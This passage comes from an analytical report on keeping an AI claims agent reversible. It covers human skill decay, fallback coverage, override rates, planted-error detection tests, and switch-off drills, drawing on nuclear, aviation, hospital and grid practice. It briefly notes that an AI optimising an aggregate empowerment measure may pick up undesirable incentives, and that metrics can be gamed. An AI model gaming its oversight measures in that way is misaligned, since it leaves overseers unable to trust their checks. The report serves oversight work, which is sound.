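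The assumed loss of 10 per cent a month is deliberately severe. Handlers who work through an outage should get better with practice, so the insurer would lose capacity mainly through resignations and exhaustion. It would then need a smaller reserve, but that reserve would still have to exist before the outage.

### The enrichment paradox

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, make a much bolder claim: once AI becomes good enough, human skill can collapse abruptly. Their model tracks people's skill, H, and the share of work they delegate, D, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

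dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

In the equation for skill, people learn at a rate α from the work they still do themselves, and learn faster if they already have some skill. The small constant ε, set at 0.01, lets people with no skill start learning. People forget at a rate β, in proportion to how much they delegate. In the equation for delegation, people delegate more when the AI's ability, K, is greater than their own, at a speed set by γ. They also copy others, where D̄ is average delegation and δ is the strength of social pressure.

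For any K below 1, the equations have two stable outcomes, in which people either keep all their skill and delegate nothing or lose it all and delegate everything. Park and colleagues simulated 100 people with some random variation. Average skill ended above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but it dropped to 0.594 at K = 0.85 and 0.162 at K = 0.90. They conclude that K has a critical threshold near 0.85.

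The threshold of 0.85 appears only in the simulation. In the equations, the skilled outcome stays stable until K reaches 1. Park and colleagues attribute the earlier collapse to random variation, although they write in their supplement that the threshold is near 0.85 in both versions. Starting skill probably matters too, since a system with two stable outcomes can end in either one depending on where it starts. The simulated people all began with a skill of about 0.8, and the robustness tests varied five other parameters but not starting skill.

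Park and colleagues test the model on mathematics scores from PISA, an international school assessment, in 15 countries. With three fitted parameters, the model accounts for 94.6 per cent of the variation. But it uses internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation, and the data end in 2022, before the release of GPT-4. The pandemic, curriculum reforms and demographic change could also have affected the scores. Park and colleagues acknowledge that these data can't establish causation, and that current evidence supports their rates of forgetting but not the threshold. Even the rates are rough, because they treat 38 per cent of airline pilots failing certain tasks as a 38 per cent loss of skill.

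The paper measures K by dividing an AI model's scores on four professional tests by those of human experts. On this measure, GPT-4 passed the threshold in March 2023 with a score of 0.86. A corrected bar exam result would lower that to 0.83, but GPT-4o reached 0.94 the following year. Studies published since then report modest or disputed losses of skill, not a collapse. A collapse could still come, because the simulation's time steps don't correspond to any fixed number of months. But the threshold is not much use as a warning if AI passed it years ago without obvious effect.

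The claim that lost skill is practically irreversible is also weaker than it looks. Park and colleagues estimate that people with no skill left would need about 2,000 time steps without AI to regain half of it, but solving their equation gives about 92, because learning speeds up as skill returns. Full delegation halves skill in about 23 steps, so recovery takes about four times as long as the loss. That is slow enough to worry an insurer, but it does not support the paper's claim that a decade of delegation would take centuries to reverse. An insurer can also hire skilled people from elsewhere, at least until other insurers have lost theirs.

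Park and colleagues recommend requiring people to do 20 per cent of their tasks without AI. At K = 0.9, this raises final skill from 0.159 to 0.305, which they describe as preserving 92 per cent more skill. The figure is correct, but people would still end up with less than a third of full skill. Park and colleagues set the threshold for resilience at 0.5, and people would have to do 40 per cent of their tasks unaided to reach it. Practice surely helps, but this model is a poor basis for deciding how much practice an insurer needs.

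### Four ways to keep people in practice

The nuclear and airline industries have required recent practice for years, and their rules are more useful to an insurer than any of these models. Gan and Gan describe the American rules. To keep an active licence, a nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work before returning to the job. Licensed operators also take an operating test every year and practise specified emergencies, using a simulator where necessary. To serve on a flight, an airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days.

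The reactor rule is the better one to copy because it combines a practice quota with a test and a way for people who fall behind to requalify. A recommendation to practise is much weaker. In 2013, the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, the US transport department's inspector general found that the agency had no process to ensure that pilots maintained their manual skills, and was poorly placed to find out how often they flew manually.

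An insurer that copied the quota of seven shifts would need each of its 50 reserve handlers to spend seven days a quarter deciding claims without AI. That is 350 working days, or nearly six full-time jobs. The handlers would decide about 2,800 claims, less than 5 per cent of the total. The insurer should pick these claims at random, because if managers skip the difficult ones, handlers will practise only what they already do well. Seven days may be too many or too few. Gan and Gan argue that the minimum should be based on the required level of detection, not on a number of hours.

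Rotation would suit the 20 former handlers who now work in other departments. Each could return to claims for a week or so every quarter, which would also show whether their logins and payment permissions still work. Their current departments would have to do without them during that time. None of the studies described here tests how well rotation preserves skill.

Simulation is the best way to practise handling rare events. The insurer could give handlers old files from a major flood, some with deliberate errors added. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 review of medical education that found simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. But old files won't include a customer who changes their story on the phone, and Gan and Gan caution that each task needs a separate check that its exercises cover the full range of real cases.

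Retained specialists, who decide claims by hand all the time, would stay the sharpest. But ten of them could decide only 80 claims a day, and the insurer would struggle if a few resigned together. They are most valuable as teachers, since other people can relearn the job much faster from someone who still does it. An insurer could sensibly keep a few specialists to teach and use the quota to maintain everyone else's skills.

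Handlers might need less separate practice if they recorded their own decision before seeing the agent's. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment with 199 people in which interfaces that made users think harder about AI recommendations reduced overreliance, although users liked them less. The experiment did not test whether people kept their skills, but deciding first is closer to unaided work than approving a draft.

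### When another system or a pause costs less

Paying for nearly six full-time jobs' worth of practice may be a poor use of money, because a second provider's model could cost less and decide all 1,000 claims a day. Gan and Gan accept that an organisation may need few or no people in reserve if another checker, a safe delay or outside experts can protect it in time. People may also be unable to meet a very strict standard. In Gan and Gan's model, catching 99 per cent of errors without the checker takes more than six times the skill that the organisation with the medium checker keeps.

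Many insurance claims can wait. If 100 of the 1,000 daily claims are urgent, 13 handlers who have stayed in practice could decide those while the rest of the reserve spent a week refreshing their skills. The insurer would have to relax its requirement of 400 claims a day for that week and accept a larger backlog, but it could keep far fewer people in constant practice.

It could also tell handlers to hold more claims for a second look during an outage. In Gan and Gan's model, when reviewers wrongly flag 20 per cent of sound work instead of 5 per cent, detection at the start of an outage rises from 21.5 to 50.6 per cent for the organisation with the strong checker. This requires no extra training, though more honest customers would have to wait.

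With these alternatives, many deployments can reasonably keep a smaller reserve, but not those where a fault shared by both models or a long halt to automated decisions would be intolerable. The alternatives also depend on human skill, because someone has to work out the right answers for new test claims. An insurer with nobody who can decide a claim without AI can't tell whether the second model is right or when it is safe to end the pause.

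## Measuring how reversible a deployment remains

An insurer that uses an AI agent to handle claims can meet its reversibility requirement on launch day and fail it a few months later without anyone noticing. Its claims department already counts decisions, errors, complaints and waiting times, but while the agent is running, those figures measure the combined work of staff and AI. The insurer's ability to withdraw the agent depends on how well staff can handle claims without it.

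### Fallback coverage

The simplest useful measure is fallback coverage, which compares what the fallback could deliver with the minimum service level:

fallback coverage = (available people × claims each can decide per day) / minimum service level.

Suppose the insurer has simplified its manual procedure, so that a practised handler can decide 15 claims a day without AI, up from eight. With 40 trained people available, the department could decide 600 claims a day. The minimum service level is 400, so coverage is 1.5. A year later, only 22 trained people are available, and lack of practice has slowed them to 12 claims a day each. They could decide 264 claims a day, so coverage has fallen to 0.66. Over the same year, the agent has become more accurate, customers wait half as long and complaints have fallen by a third, so every figure in the department's monthly report has improved.

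Refresher training alone would not fix the shortfall, because 22 people deciding 15 claims a day each can handle only 330. If headcount and speed both fell steadily, coverage dropped below 1 in the seventh month, and an insurer that checked once a year would discover this more than five months late. An alarm based only on headcount would also be late, because the insurer needs 27 people at the original speed and still had that many until the ninth month.

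The arithmetic is easy, but the inputs can be misleading. The headcount should include only people who have working logins and payment authority and whom no other department will need in the same emergency. The speed should be based on claims that handlers recently decided without AI while keeping errors within the 3 per cent that the requirement allows.

### Direct measures and early signs

Fallback coverage is an estimate. Measuring reversibility directly requires undoing something or running on the fallback, either in an exercise or during a real failure. Managers can collect early signs every week while the agent is running, but these are only indirect evidence of what would happen without it.

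| Measure | Kind | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to revert | Direct | Hours from the order to withdraw until handlers reach 400 claims a day | Time spent noticing the fault and deciding to act |
| Service level on fallback | Direct | Claims decided per day, and their accuracy | Whether handlers could keep it up for 20 days |
| Cost of reverting | Direct | Overtime, temporary staff and repairs to wrong decisions | Losses that fall on claimants |
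| Share of effects restorable | Direct | The fraction of the agent's actions that staff could reverse | How serious the remaining actions are |
| Unaided practice hours | Early sign | Time people spend deciding claims without AI | Whether they learn anything, or see only easy claims |
| Override rate | Early sign | How often handlers reject the agent's decision | Why the rate changes |
| Number of qualified staff | Early sign | The largest team the insurer could call on | How fast and how well they would work |
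| Share of steps only the AI performs | Early sign | Parts of the job in which nobody has recent experience | Steps where people only approve what the AI prepared |

Time to revert needs a strict definition. At a coverage of 0.66, the insurer's handlers never reach 400 claims a day, so its time to revert is undefined. A manager who measured only until the first handlers logged in might still report 20 hours. The cost of reverting differs from switching cost, which is what the insurer would pay to change provider and keep using AI.

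The share of a deployment's effects that can be reversed depends on how soon someone tries, since a customer may return a mistaken payment the next day but have spent it a month later. Even if 99 per cent of the effects can be reversed, the lasting harm may be serious if the other 1 per cent are leaked medical reports.

### What an override rate can hide

In the RAND interview, Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how far the AI's authority extends. The override rate is the easiest of these to collect, but it is probably also the easiest to misread.

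Suppose handlers review the agent's refusals. The agent gets 8 per cent of them wrong and the handlers catch three quarters of the mistakes, so they override 6 per cent. A year later they override 1.5 per cent. The agent may have improved and now get only 2 per cent wrong, with the handlers still catching three quarters. Or it may still get 8 per cent wrong while the handlers catch fewer than one mistake in five. The override rate is the same in both cases, but out of every 1,000 refusals, 5 wrong ones reach customers in the first case and 65 in the second.

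A high rate doesn't prove good oversight either. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes this point about correction rates and recommends combining them with reviews of individual cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists a more specific remedy, auditing a sample of the cases in which the person agreed with the AI. If a senior handler reassessed 100 of the approved refusals without seeing the agent's answer, the insurer could expect to find six or seven errors in the bad case and at most one in the good case.

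Experienced users may also approve fewer actions and still supervise well. Anthropic studied how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent work longer without approving each step but interrupt it more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes this increase as small. A count of approvals would show the decline in step-by-step checking but miss the interruptions.

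How busy or confident reviewers appear is also a poor guide to whether they will catch a defect. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with an AI agent. The agent's code sometimes contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the finished work at four or five out of five. How fast they typed or moved the cursor did not distinguish successes from failures. Successful participants did spend a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading.

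They also took nearly twice as long, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8. An insurer could therefore track how long handlers spend on each review, though part of the difference may be time spent fixing defects after finding them.

### Testing people with planted errors

Gan and Gan propose a protocol that the insurer could use to find out whether its agent has improved or its handlers have stopped catching mistakes. The insurer first specifies the kind of error that people must catch, such as a refusal based on a misread policy clause. It also specifies how quickly they must catch it and what information they would still have without the agent. The test cases should resemble the claims people would face during an outage, just as the agent's own test claims should resemble real ones.

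Real errors of one kind are often too rare to test with, so the insurer plants them in claims that experts have already verified. The test covers only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant, and its results depend heavily on how difficult the planted errors are. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, between 8 and 75 per cent of participants fixed the silent defect, depending on the task, so an insurer that changes its test every year needs to keep the difficulty steady.

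Timing may also matter. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects right after a task that had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The samples are small, but testing handlers just after a well-publicised mistake will probably overstate their usual vigilance.

Handlers judge one set of cases with the AI's help and a comparable new set without it. Both sets include sound claims, because a handler who rejected everything would catch every error. The insurer then calculates the sensitivity index

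d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of sound work wrongly flagged),

where z converts a share into a distance from the middle of the normal curve. Half is at the middle, so z(50%) = 0, while z(5%) = −1.645. A person who merely guesses scores a d′ of zero.

In Gan and Gan's simulated example, reviewers wrongly flag 5 per cent of sound work. They catch 50.0 per cent of errors unaided and 91.1 per cent with an automated checker, which gives

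unaided d′ = 0 + 1.645 = 1.645, and aided d′ = 1.348 + 1.645 = 2.993.

The model squares these values, which gives 2.71 for the reviewers alone and 8.96 with the checker. The checker therefore contributes 6.25. Subtracting the baseline of 0.25 from 2.71 gives the reviewers a capability of 2.46.

Suppose the organisation wants people to catch 90 per cent of errors without the checker. The required d′ is 1.645 + 1.282, or about 2.93. Its square is 8.56, and subtracting the baseline leaves a required capability of 8.31, about 3.4 times the reviewers' 2.46. A manager who looked only at the aided figure of 91.1 per cent would think the organisation had already met the target. If the organisation accepted wrongly flagging 20 per cent of sound work during an outage, the required capability would fall to 4.26, still well above what the reviewers have.

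People's results with AI help are not a reliable measure of their ability without it. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, predictions based on the phase with AI available overestimated how well people who had used it would do alone and underestimated those who hadn't. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* cites a study of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform, in which students' results rose on unsupervised work and fell on supervised work after ChatGPT's release.

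The protocol tests the checker alone on the same cases. If the checker scores 6.25 but adds only 4 to the reviewers' result, the checker and the reviewers may be using the same evidence, or the reviewers may be deferring to the checker when it is wrong. The gap can also arise because the checker gives only a pass or a fail. Repeating the test on current work can reveal degradation that would otherwise go unnoticed.

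The organisation measures how fast skill fades by repeating the unaided test and recording everyone's practice and training between tests. Capability in the next period equals the survival rate, q, times present capability, plus whatever practice and training have added. The simulation uses a q of 0.85, so a capability of 2.46 falls to 2.09 after one period without practice or training.

Training lag comes from records of how long earlier trainees took to become competent. If the lag is four periods and no one is already in training, meeting the 90 per cent target throughout an outage would require a starting reserve of 8.31 / 0.85³ ≈ 13.5, or 5.5 times the reviewers' present capability.

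### Why a small test cannot show a yearly decline

Suppose each period is a year and the organisation tests its reviewers annually on 100 cases with errors and 100 without. A loss of 0.37 would reduce the share of errors they catch from 50 to about 45 per cent. But even if their skill stayed the same, chance would often move the count by five up or down. False alarms add more uncertainty, because the reviewers should flag only about five of the 100 sound cases, and two more or fewer would change d′ noticeably.

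Gan and Gan put the standard error, the typical size of such chance variation, at about 0.8 for the square of d′. That is more than twice the loss the organisation is trying to detect, and comparing two tests combines the errors of both. By the same approximation, each test would need roughly 3,600 cases of each kind for the loss to reach twice its standard error. That would take 36 people, each sitting the full 200-case test and then sitting it again a year later. Waiting longer doesn't help much, because even after four years without practice the loss would be only slightly larger than the error.

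A 200-case test can still distinguish the reviewers' 2.71 from the 8.56 required for a 90 per cent target. The insurer can use it to check whether its handlers are close to the target, and rely on practice records for warning of a decline between tests. If it can include more cases, it should add sound ones. Using 400 sound cases instead of 100 reduces the standard error of d′ from 0.25 to 0.16.

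The protocol also measures accuracy but not speed, so it can't replace fallback coverage. It doesn't measure persistence either. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports experiments in which people who had lost access to AI gave up more often than those who had never used it. The insurer should count the claims that handlers leave unfinished, because an accuracy score might omit them.

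### Recording what the AI does

These tests require the insurer to know which work it has delegated. Bara (2026) proposes a delegation registry in *HAIF*, a framework for teams that combine people and AI. For each type of task, the team records how much autonomy the AI has, who is accountable for its output, what evidence supports the arrangement and when somebody last reviewed it.

The framework has four tiers of autonomy, from an AI that assists a person to one that works independently within limits. A task moves up a tier only after at least three, five or eight review cycles with good results, depending on the tier. It moves down immediately after a critical error, and any team member can move it down without approval. For tasks above the lowest tier, the team also schedules periods in which people work without AI. In Bara's invented example, a developer mentions not having written a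 unit test (a small check on a piece of code) from scratch in three months, so the team schedules one of these periods.

The registry's evidence mainly covers how well the AI performs, so a team could move a task down a tier on paper even though nobody has the time or skill to take it over. An insurer could fix this by adding two columns, one for the date someone last did the task without AI and one for the task's fallback coverage. A coverage of 0.66 for burst-pipe claims would then be hard to overlook, even if the agent had a good record.

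The registry works best when the AI produces a separate piece of work that somebody can check. Bara acknowledges that it fits poorly when a person and an AI develop something together over a long conversation. For example, an insurer would have trouble classifying a settlement that a handler worked out with a chatbot over an afternoon.

### Measuring a whole society

Some researchers want to track the same kind of loss across economies and governments. Moon and Boudreaux say no widely accepted metrics exist for this, and propose tracking the distribution, smallest size and human membership of the decisive coalitions in their model. According to the June 2026 interview, RAND is developing "agency audits", which governments, companies and researchers could use to assess how each new model might affect human decision-making.

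Such an audit could be useful if it showed, for example, that a model tends to narrow the options people see. It could not show whether a particular deployment is reversible, so the insurer would still have to count its own handlers.

A society-wide index could draw on AI companies' usage records, though these contain little evidence of what people can do without AI. *Who's in Charge?* looked for signs of disempowerment in conversations with AI assistants and found that the potential for it was rising in user feedback data, for uncertain reasons. Controlled studies do measure unaided ability, but most have no more than about a thousand participants. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* proposes linking consenting users' records to independent tests of the same people.

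Until an index measures how quickly institutions lose capacity, forecasts have to assume a rate. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) assumes a loss of 8 per cent a year, based on research into outsourcing and other forms of lost skill, and tests values from 3 to 15 per cent. If nothing replaced the lost capacity, half of it would be gone after about 23 years at the lowest rate and just over four at the highest. That range is too wide for a government to judge how urgently it should act. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it, even within military AI.

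### One score, and how people game it

If the board insists on a single reversibility score, it should use the lowest result, because an average can hide the one failure that matters. Suppose the insurer divides each result by its requirement, so that 1 is a pass, and inverts the ratio where lower is better. Its first handlers start within 20 hours against a limit of 24 (1.2), make errors in 2.5 per cent of decisions against a limit of 3 (1.2), and can keep going for 22 days against a requirement of 20 (1.1). With coverage at 0.66, the average is 1.04 and the insurer passes, even though it would leave more than a third of the required claims undecided. Han and Boyle's revocability frontier avoids this problem by keeping risk and service separate.

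Any of these measures will become less informative once someone's bonus depends on it. If managers demand an override rate of at least 5 per cent, handlers can meet it by changing trivial details. A department can raise its fallback coverage by listing people who haven't decided a claim in two years, and improve its d′ by reusing planted errors that everyone recognises.

AI systems can cause similar problems when a measure becomes their objective. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) defines an aggregate measure of people's power to achieve many different goals and studies an AI that tries to increase it. According to the paper, the resulting incentives are mostly desirable, but some may be less so.

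Someone outside the claims department should therefore choose the people and cases for each test at random and write new errors to plant. The insurer should also decide in advance which result counts most, because a manager who can choose among measures after seeing the results will usually find one that looks reassuring. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that in the Polish colonoscopy study, the share of examinations in which doctors found an adenoma fell, but the number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly.

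### Which measures have been validated

No one has validated any of these measures as a predictor of how well an organisation will cope when it withdraws an AI system. Psychologists have used d′ for decades to measure how well people detect things, but Gan and Gan describe their own protocol as "not a validated checklist". The best support for any of the early signs is that recent practice predicted how well airline pilots flew by hand, but nobody has shown the same for claims handlers. Bara has not tested the delegation registry in the field and describes its thresholds as estimates that still need calibration. The coalition metrics come from a mathematical model.

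Better evidence would require comparison groups. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study in which accuracy on new items fell over several weeks of AI use. The study didn't follow a similar group without AI, so it is unclear whether AI use caused the decline. Gan and Gan propose introducing an automated checker to teams in random order and periodically testing everyone without it, which would help separate the checker's effect from other changes over time.

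The insurer can check its own coverage figure much sooner. If 22 handlers work for a day without the agent and decide 190 claims instead of the predicted 264, the true coverage is below 0.5.

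## Testing reversal by switching the AI off

The insurer runs a reversal drill when it turns off its claims agent for a day and leaves the work to its handlers. The drill gives it a record of what the fallback did, to replace its estimate of what the fallback could do. Because the drill also makes some customers wait, the insurer should first find as many faults as it can by cheaper and safer means.

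### Five tests, from a meeting to a surprise

The tests below are ordered from least to most realistic and risky. The costs are invented figures for a hypothetical team of 50 trained handlers who each decide eight claims a day.

| Test | What it shows | What it cannot show | Cost | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion exercise | Whether managers agree on who orders the withdrawal and what else depends on the agent | Whether anyone can do the work | Ten people for three hours | A real incident needs the same people |
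| Failover of one component | Whether a switch works, such as sending claims to the second provider's model | Whether people could cope if both models failed | Two engineers for a day | The replacement fails its test claims, or a customer is paid twice |
| Withdrawal for a random 5 per cent of claims | How quickly and accurately handlers decide ordinary claims alone | Whether the department could carry the full load | Just over six handlers a day | An urgent claim nears its 24-hour limit |
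| Full day without AI | How many claims the whole department can decide | Whether it could start without warning or keep going for weeks | 50 handlers for a day, and about 600 late decisions | Urgent claims are likely to miss their limit, or reviewers find errors well above 3 per cent |
| Unannounced withdrawal | Time to revert, including the time it takes to reach people | Whether the department could keep going for weeks | As for the full day, plus up to 24 hours with few decisions | As for the full day, or a storm or a wave of sickness begins |

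The random 5 per cent is probably the best value. It gives handlers 50 claims a day, or 1,000 in 20 working days, which is enough to measure an error rate of 3 per cent to within about one percentage point. These claims can also count towards the handlers' regular practice, since the insurer picks practice claims at random too.

If the insurer announces a day without AI, the handlers are already at their desks when the agent stops. The insurer therefore learns its service level but not how long it takes to revert. Its requirement allows 24 hours for this, so an unannounced drill should last at least two days, one to revert and one to see whether the department then reaches 400 claims.

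Someone outside the claims department should have the power to stop a drill, under conditions set in advance. The insurer should record a stopped drill as a failure. Otherwise the record will look perfect, because only the drills that go well will be completed.

### How long and how often

If the AI agent is switched off for one hour of an eight-hour day, 125 claims arrive and the 50 handlers decide 50 of them. Once it is back on, the agent can clear the other 75 before lunch, and no customer will notice. After three days at the minimum service level, 1,800 claims are waiting. Suppose one waiting customer in ten telephones each day and each call takes six minutes. Calls then take up 18 hours a day, the time of more than two handlers. After 20 days, with 12,000 claims waiting, they take up 120 hours a day, the time of 15 handlers, and a department that could decide 400 claims a day can decide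 only about 280. A one-hour or one-day test would miss this effect. A one-hour test also doesn't include a handover between shifts or a second day of work for tired staff.

The insurer can run a one-day drill that starts as if it were day 20, with colleagues playing the 1,200 callers, because it can hardly practise for 20 days.

Most outages are short, but some last for weeks or months. *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* (Slater-Robins, 2026) reports that the overlapping failures of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in September 2026 lasted two to three hours. *Digital Twin–Based Virtual Hospital Platform for IT Outage Disaster Response Training* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a 20-year study of Dutch hospitals, which found 39 computer failures that disrupted emergency care. Hospitals resolved 92 per cent of them within hours. The paper also cites the 2024 attack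 on the American payments firm Change Healthcare, which forced health organisations back to paper for weeks or months. A shutdown ordered by a government could last as long. *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) describes proposed US laws that would require developers to suspend or shut down dangerous systems, and a customer could not know in advance when such a suspension would end.

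This is a reason to run short drills often and a long one occasionally. How often depends on how fast the fallback decays. In the earlier example, the insurer's fallback coverage fell below 1 in the seventh month, so a drill every three months would have caught the shortfall in the ninth month instead of the twelfth. For the insurer's 50 handlers, four one-day drills and one three-day drill take 350 handler-days a year. If the insurer already gives each handler seven days of unaided practice every three months, the drills would use a quarter of the practice time it already pays for.

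### Three days by hand in a chemical plant

One proposal for petrochemical plants would require a drill before AI becomes the default operator, in which staff show they can run the plant safely without AI for 24 to 72 hours, within agreed limits on error. In most documented plants, AI only advises, by suggesting settings or filtering alarms. In a few it controls a unit directly, as in a 35-day field test by the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR. Separate safety systems can shut the equipment down within seconds, but they cannot make up for operators' lack of experience running the unit without AI.

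Under the proposal, the plant decides in advance what ends the AI's control: corrupted data or unstable behaviour, conditions close to a safety limit, or an operator's judgement that something is wrong. A console operator can then declare an AI emergency without waiting for permission. The shift supervisor decides how long the AI stays off, and cybersecurity staff investigate but cannot veto urgent safety decisions. The plant also sets a target time, such as 30 minutes, for bringing the unit under stable manual control. When the AI is switched back on, it only advises at first, while people keep running the unit and compare its advice with their own decisions.

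The 30-minute target tests whether the people on duty can take over. Running the test for 72 hours is useful because it also includes night crews, handovers and operators whom nobody would have picked for a demonstration. But the choice of 72 hours is a judgement that isn't based on plant data. The proposal's example, in which operators expect to stabilise a distillation column within 15 to 30 minutes but need considerably longer, is also invented.

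If a plant can safely stop production instead, running it manually for three days would mainly protect its output. The requirement makes more sense where a shutdown would deprive other people of something they need, or where restarting is dangerous. Nobody has yet worked out what an additional drill would cost and save in different industries.

### What hospitals and power grids found

Hospitals offer the closest evidence, because they must keep treating patients when their computers fail. *Resilienz gegen IT-Angriffe an Kliniken* (Pfenninger, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) describes a drill at the university hospital in Ulm, Germany, that compressed the first 72 hours of a cyberattack into three hours. The regular shift treated patients with the network running. In radiology, the laboratory, the pharmacy and the data centre, a second shift worked alongside it on paper and as if its equipment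 were disconnected.

During eight months of preparation for the drill, staff looked for every process that depended on computers, and the average share of units with a written plan for losing them rose from 1.7 to 86.7 per cent. Pfenninger and colleagues consider this preparation more important than the drill itself. The drill still exposed faults that the planning had missed. Emergency mobile phones had unreliable reception in parts of the buildings, and a planned video conference failed because too many of the phones could not go online. The hospital also learned to expect its departments' output to fall to between a third and a quarter of normal during an outage. Because it could not switch off the real network, hidden faults may remain.

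*Lessons learnt implementing a business continuity plan in critical care* (Lalmahomed, West and colleagues, 2019) describes how an intensive care unit at King's College Hospital in London lost its record system for eight hours. Staff changed to paper and kept the service running. But the network had failed only in patches, and the hospital had no general continuity plan, so staff took longer to work out what had broken. An AI agent that handles some claims and drops others could cause the same confusion, which a tidy exercise might not reveal.

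Power companies prepare for black starts, in which they restart a dead grid from generators that need no outside electricity. When the grid in Spain and Portugal collapsed shortly after 12:30 on 28 April 2025, operators restored power in Portugal just after midnight and in Spain by four in the morning, according to Power Peak Digest. The final report from the expert panel of ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, attributes the collapse to many interacting causes. heise's article on the report, *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*, notes that some generators designated for black starts failed when operators needed them. Digital Substation, a trade site, concludes from the report that black-start tests should be mandatory every three years and after any significant change to the voltage controls or protection systems.

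FERC, the US energy regulator, took part in a review of wider tests, which check that a generator can start and also power the equipment needed to restore the rest of the grid. Daily Energy Insider's *Federal study finds grid operators have sufficient blackstart resources* reports that utilities that had run such tests used the results to correct their restoration plans, computer models and drills. Similarly, the insurer's test should check more than whether a handler can log in, by following a claim until the customer is paid.

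North American grid operators also take part in a large exercise called GridEx every two years. In the sixth, participants found that a complex attack left communications "severely strained" and could "essentially halt the grid restoration process", as HSToday's *GridExVI Finds Communications Challenges That Could Cripple Response to Attacks* reports. APPA (2025), the American association of public power utilities, reports that more than 370 organisations joined the November 2025 exercise, 48 per cent more than in 2023. Higher attendance does not show that these organisations would restore power faster.

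In other fields, the practice is better documented than its results. Netflix built a program called Chaos Monkey that shuts down randomly chosen servers during working hours, when engineers are there to deal with the consequences. In 2015 the US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars, in case officers lose satellite signals. Both are sensible precautions, but neither measures how much better people cope in a real failure. The Netflix method also only partly suits a claims department, because claims handlers are not as interchangeable as servers.

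### AI-free days

Organisations that have tried working without AI have published little about how well the work went. The fullest account is *AI Play/Pause Days* by Atlassian, which sells workplace software, including an AI assistant. About 120 people used AI as much as possible on one day and avoided it on another. On the day without it, over 80 per cent felt an urge to ask AI, and nearly a quarter reached for it without thinking. Afterwards, 92 per cent felt more confident about when not to use it.

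These are reports of habits and feelings, and Atlassian does not say how much work people completed. It also let them use AI where avoiding it would block necessary work. That is reasonable for an exercise in reflection, but in a reversal drill those exceptions are the most important findings, because they show which steps nobody can do without AI. The website No AI Fridays promotes a weekly day without AI coding assistants. It lists one adopter, the web-programming project htmx, and reports no results.

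### What twelve clean drills prove

Suppose the insurer runs a drill every month for a year and passes all twelve. If the fallback's true chance of failing is p, the chance of twelve passes in a row is (1 − p)¹². Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that the record leaves plausible at 95 per cent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22.

Even if all twelve tests in a year succeed, the fallback could still fail about one time in five. A fallback that fails one time in ten would pass all twelve tests 28 per cent of the time. If one of the twelve tests fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to 34 per cent.

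To bring the limit below 5 per cent, the insurer would need 59 passes in a row, or nearly five years of monthly drills. By then, the early results would come from a department that had different staff and used a different model.

Recording each drill's output gives much more information than recording only a pass or a fail. If the twelve drills averaged 480 claims with a standard deviation of 30, and daily output follows a normal curve, the upper limit on the chance of falling below 400 is about 5.5 per cent. Twelve drills that each barely exceeded 400 would also count as twelve passes, but they would justify much less confidence.

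Both calculations assume that the drills are independent and resemble the outages the insurer will face. That assumption is usually a larger source of error than the small number of drills.

### How a drill can mislead

If one working day in twenty is exceptionally busy, there is a 54 per cent chance that none of twelve randomly chosen drill days will be, and a manager who chooses the dates will avoid busy days on purpose. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a hospital that took its main system down for an upgrade at two in the morning, for about 90 minutes. The emergency system worked, but demand was very low at that hour. Staff issued only 22 prescriptions through it, though the hospital had 1,936 inpatients.

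Drills on quiet days won't show an insurer whether it has enough handlers for the day after a storm. If 500 urgent claims arrive instead of 100, deciding them within 24 hours takes 63 handlers, so 50 would be too few. Grid operators have had to consider a similar problem. After a severe winter storm in 2022, WECC (2025), which oversees grid reliability in western North America, studied whether black-start generators would be ready in extreme cold.

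The choice of staff can inflate a drill's results just as much. In the South Korean exercise that Bae and colleagues ran in a virtual copy of their hospital, 60 staff took all seven simulated patients from registration to payment. It used about 80 hours of staff time, roughly half as much as the previous year's conventional drill. But department heads chose the participants, who then received training, and the scenario left the hospital's network working. The real hospital also sees about 3,500 outpatients a day. The exercise shows that the procedure can work, but it gives little evidence that an ordinary shift could carry it out under load. Liu and colleagues point out that the person best able to help may be busy elsewhere when the pressure is real. The insurer should therefore send one or two of its best people home during the drill, as well as choosing handlers at random.

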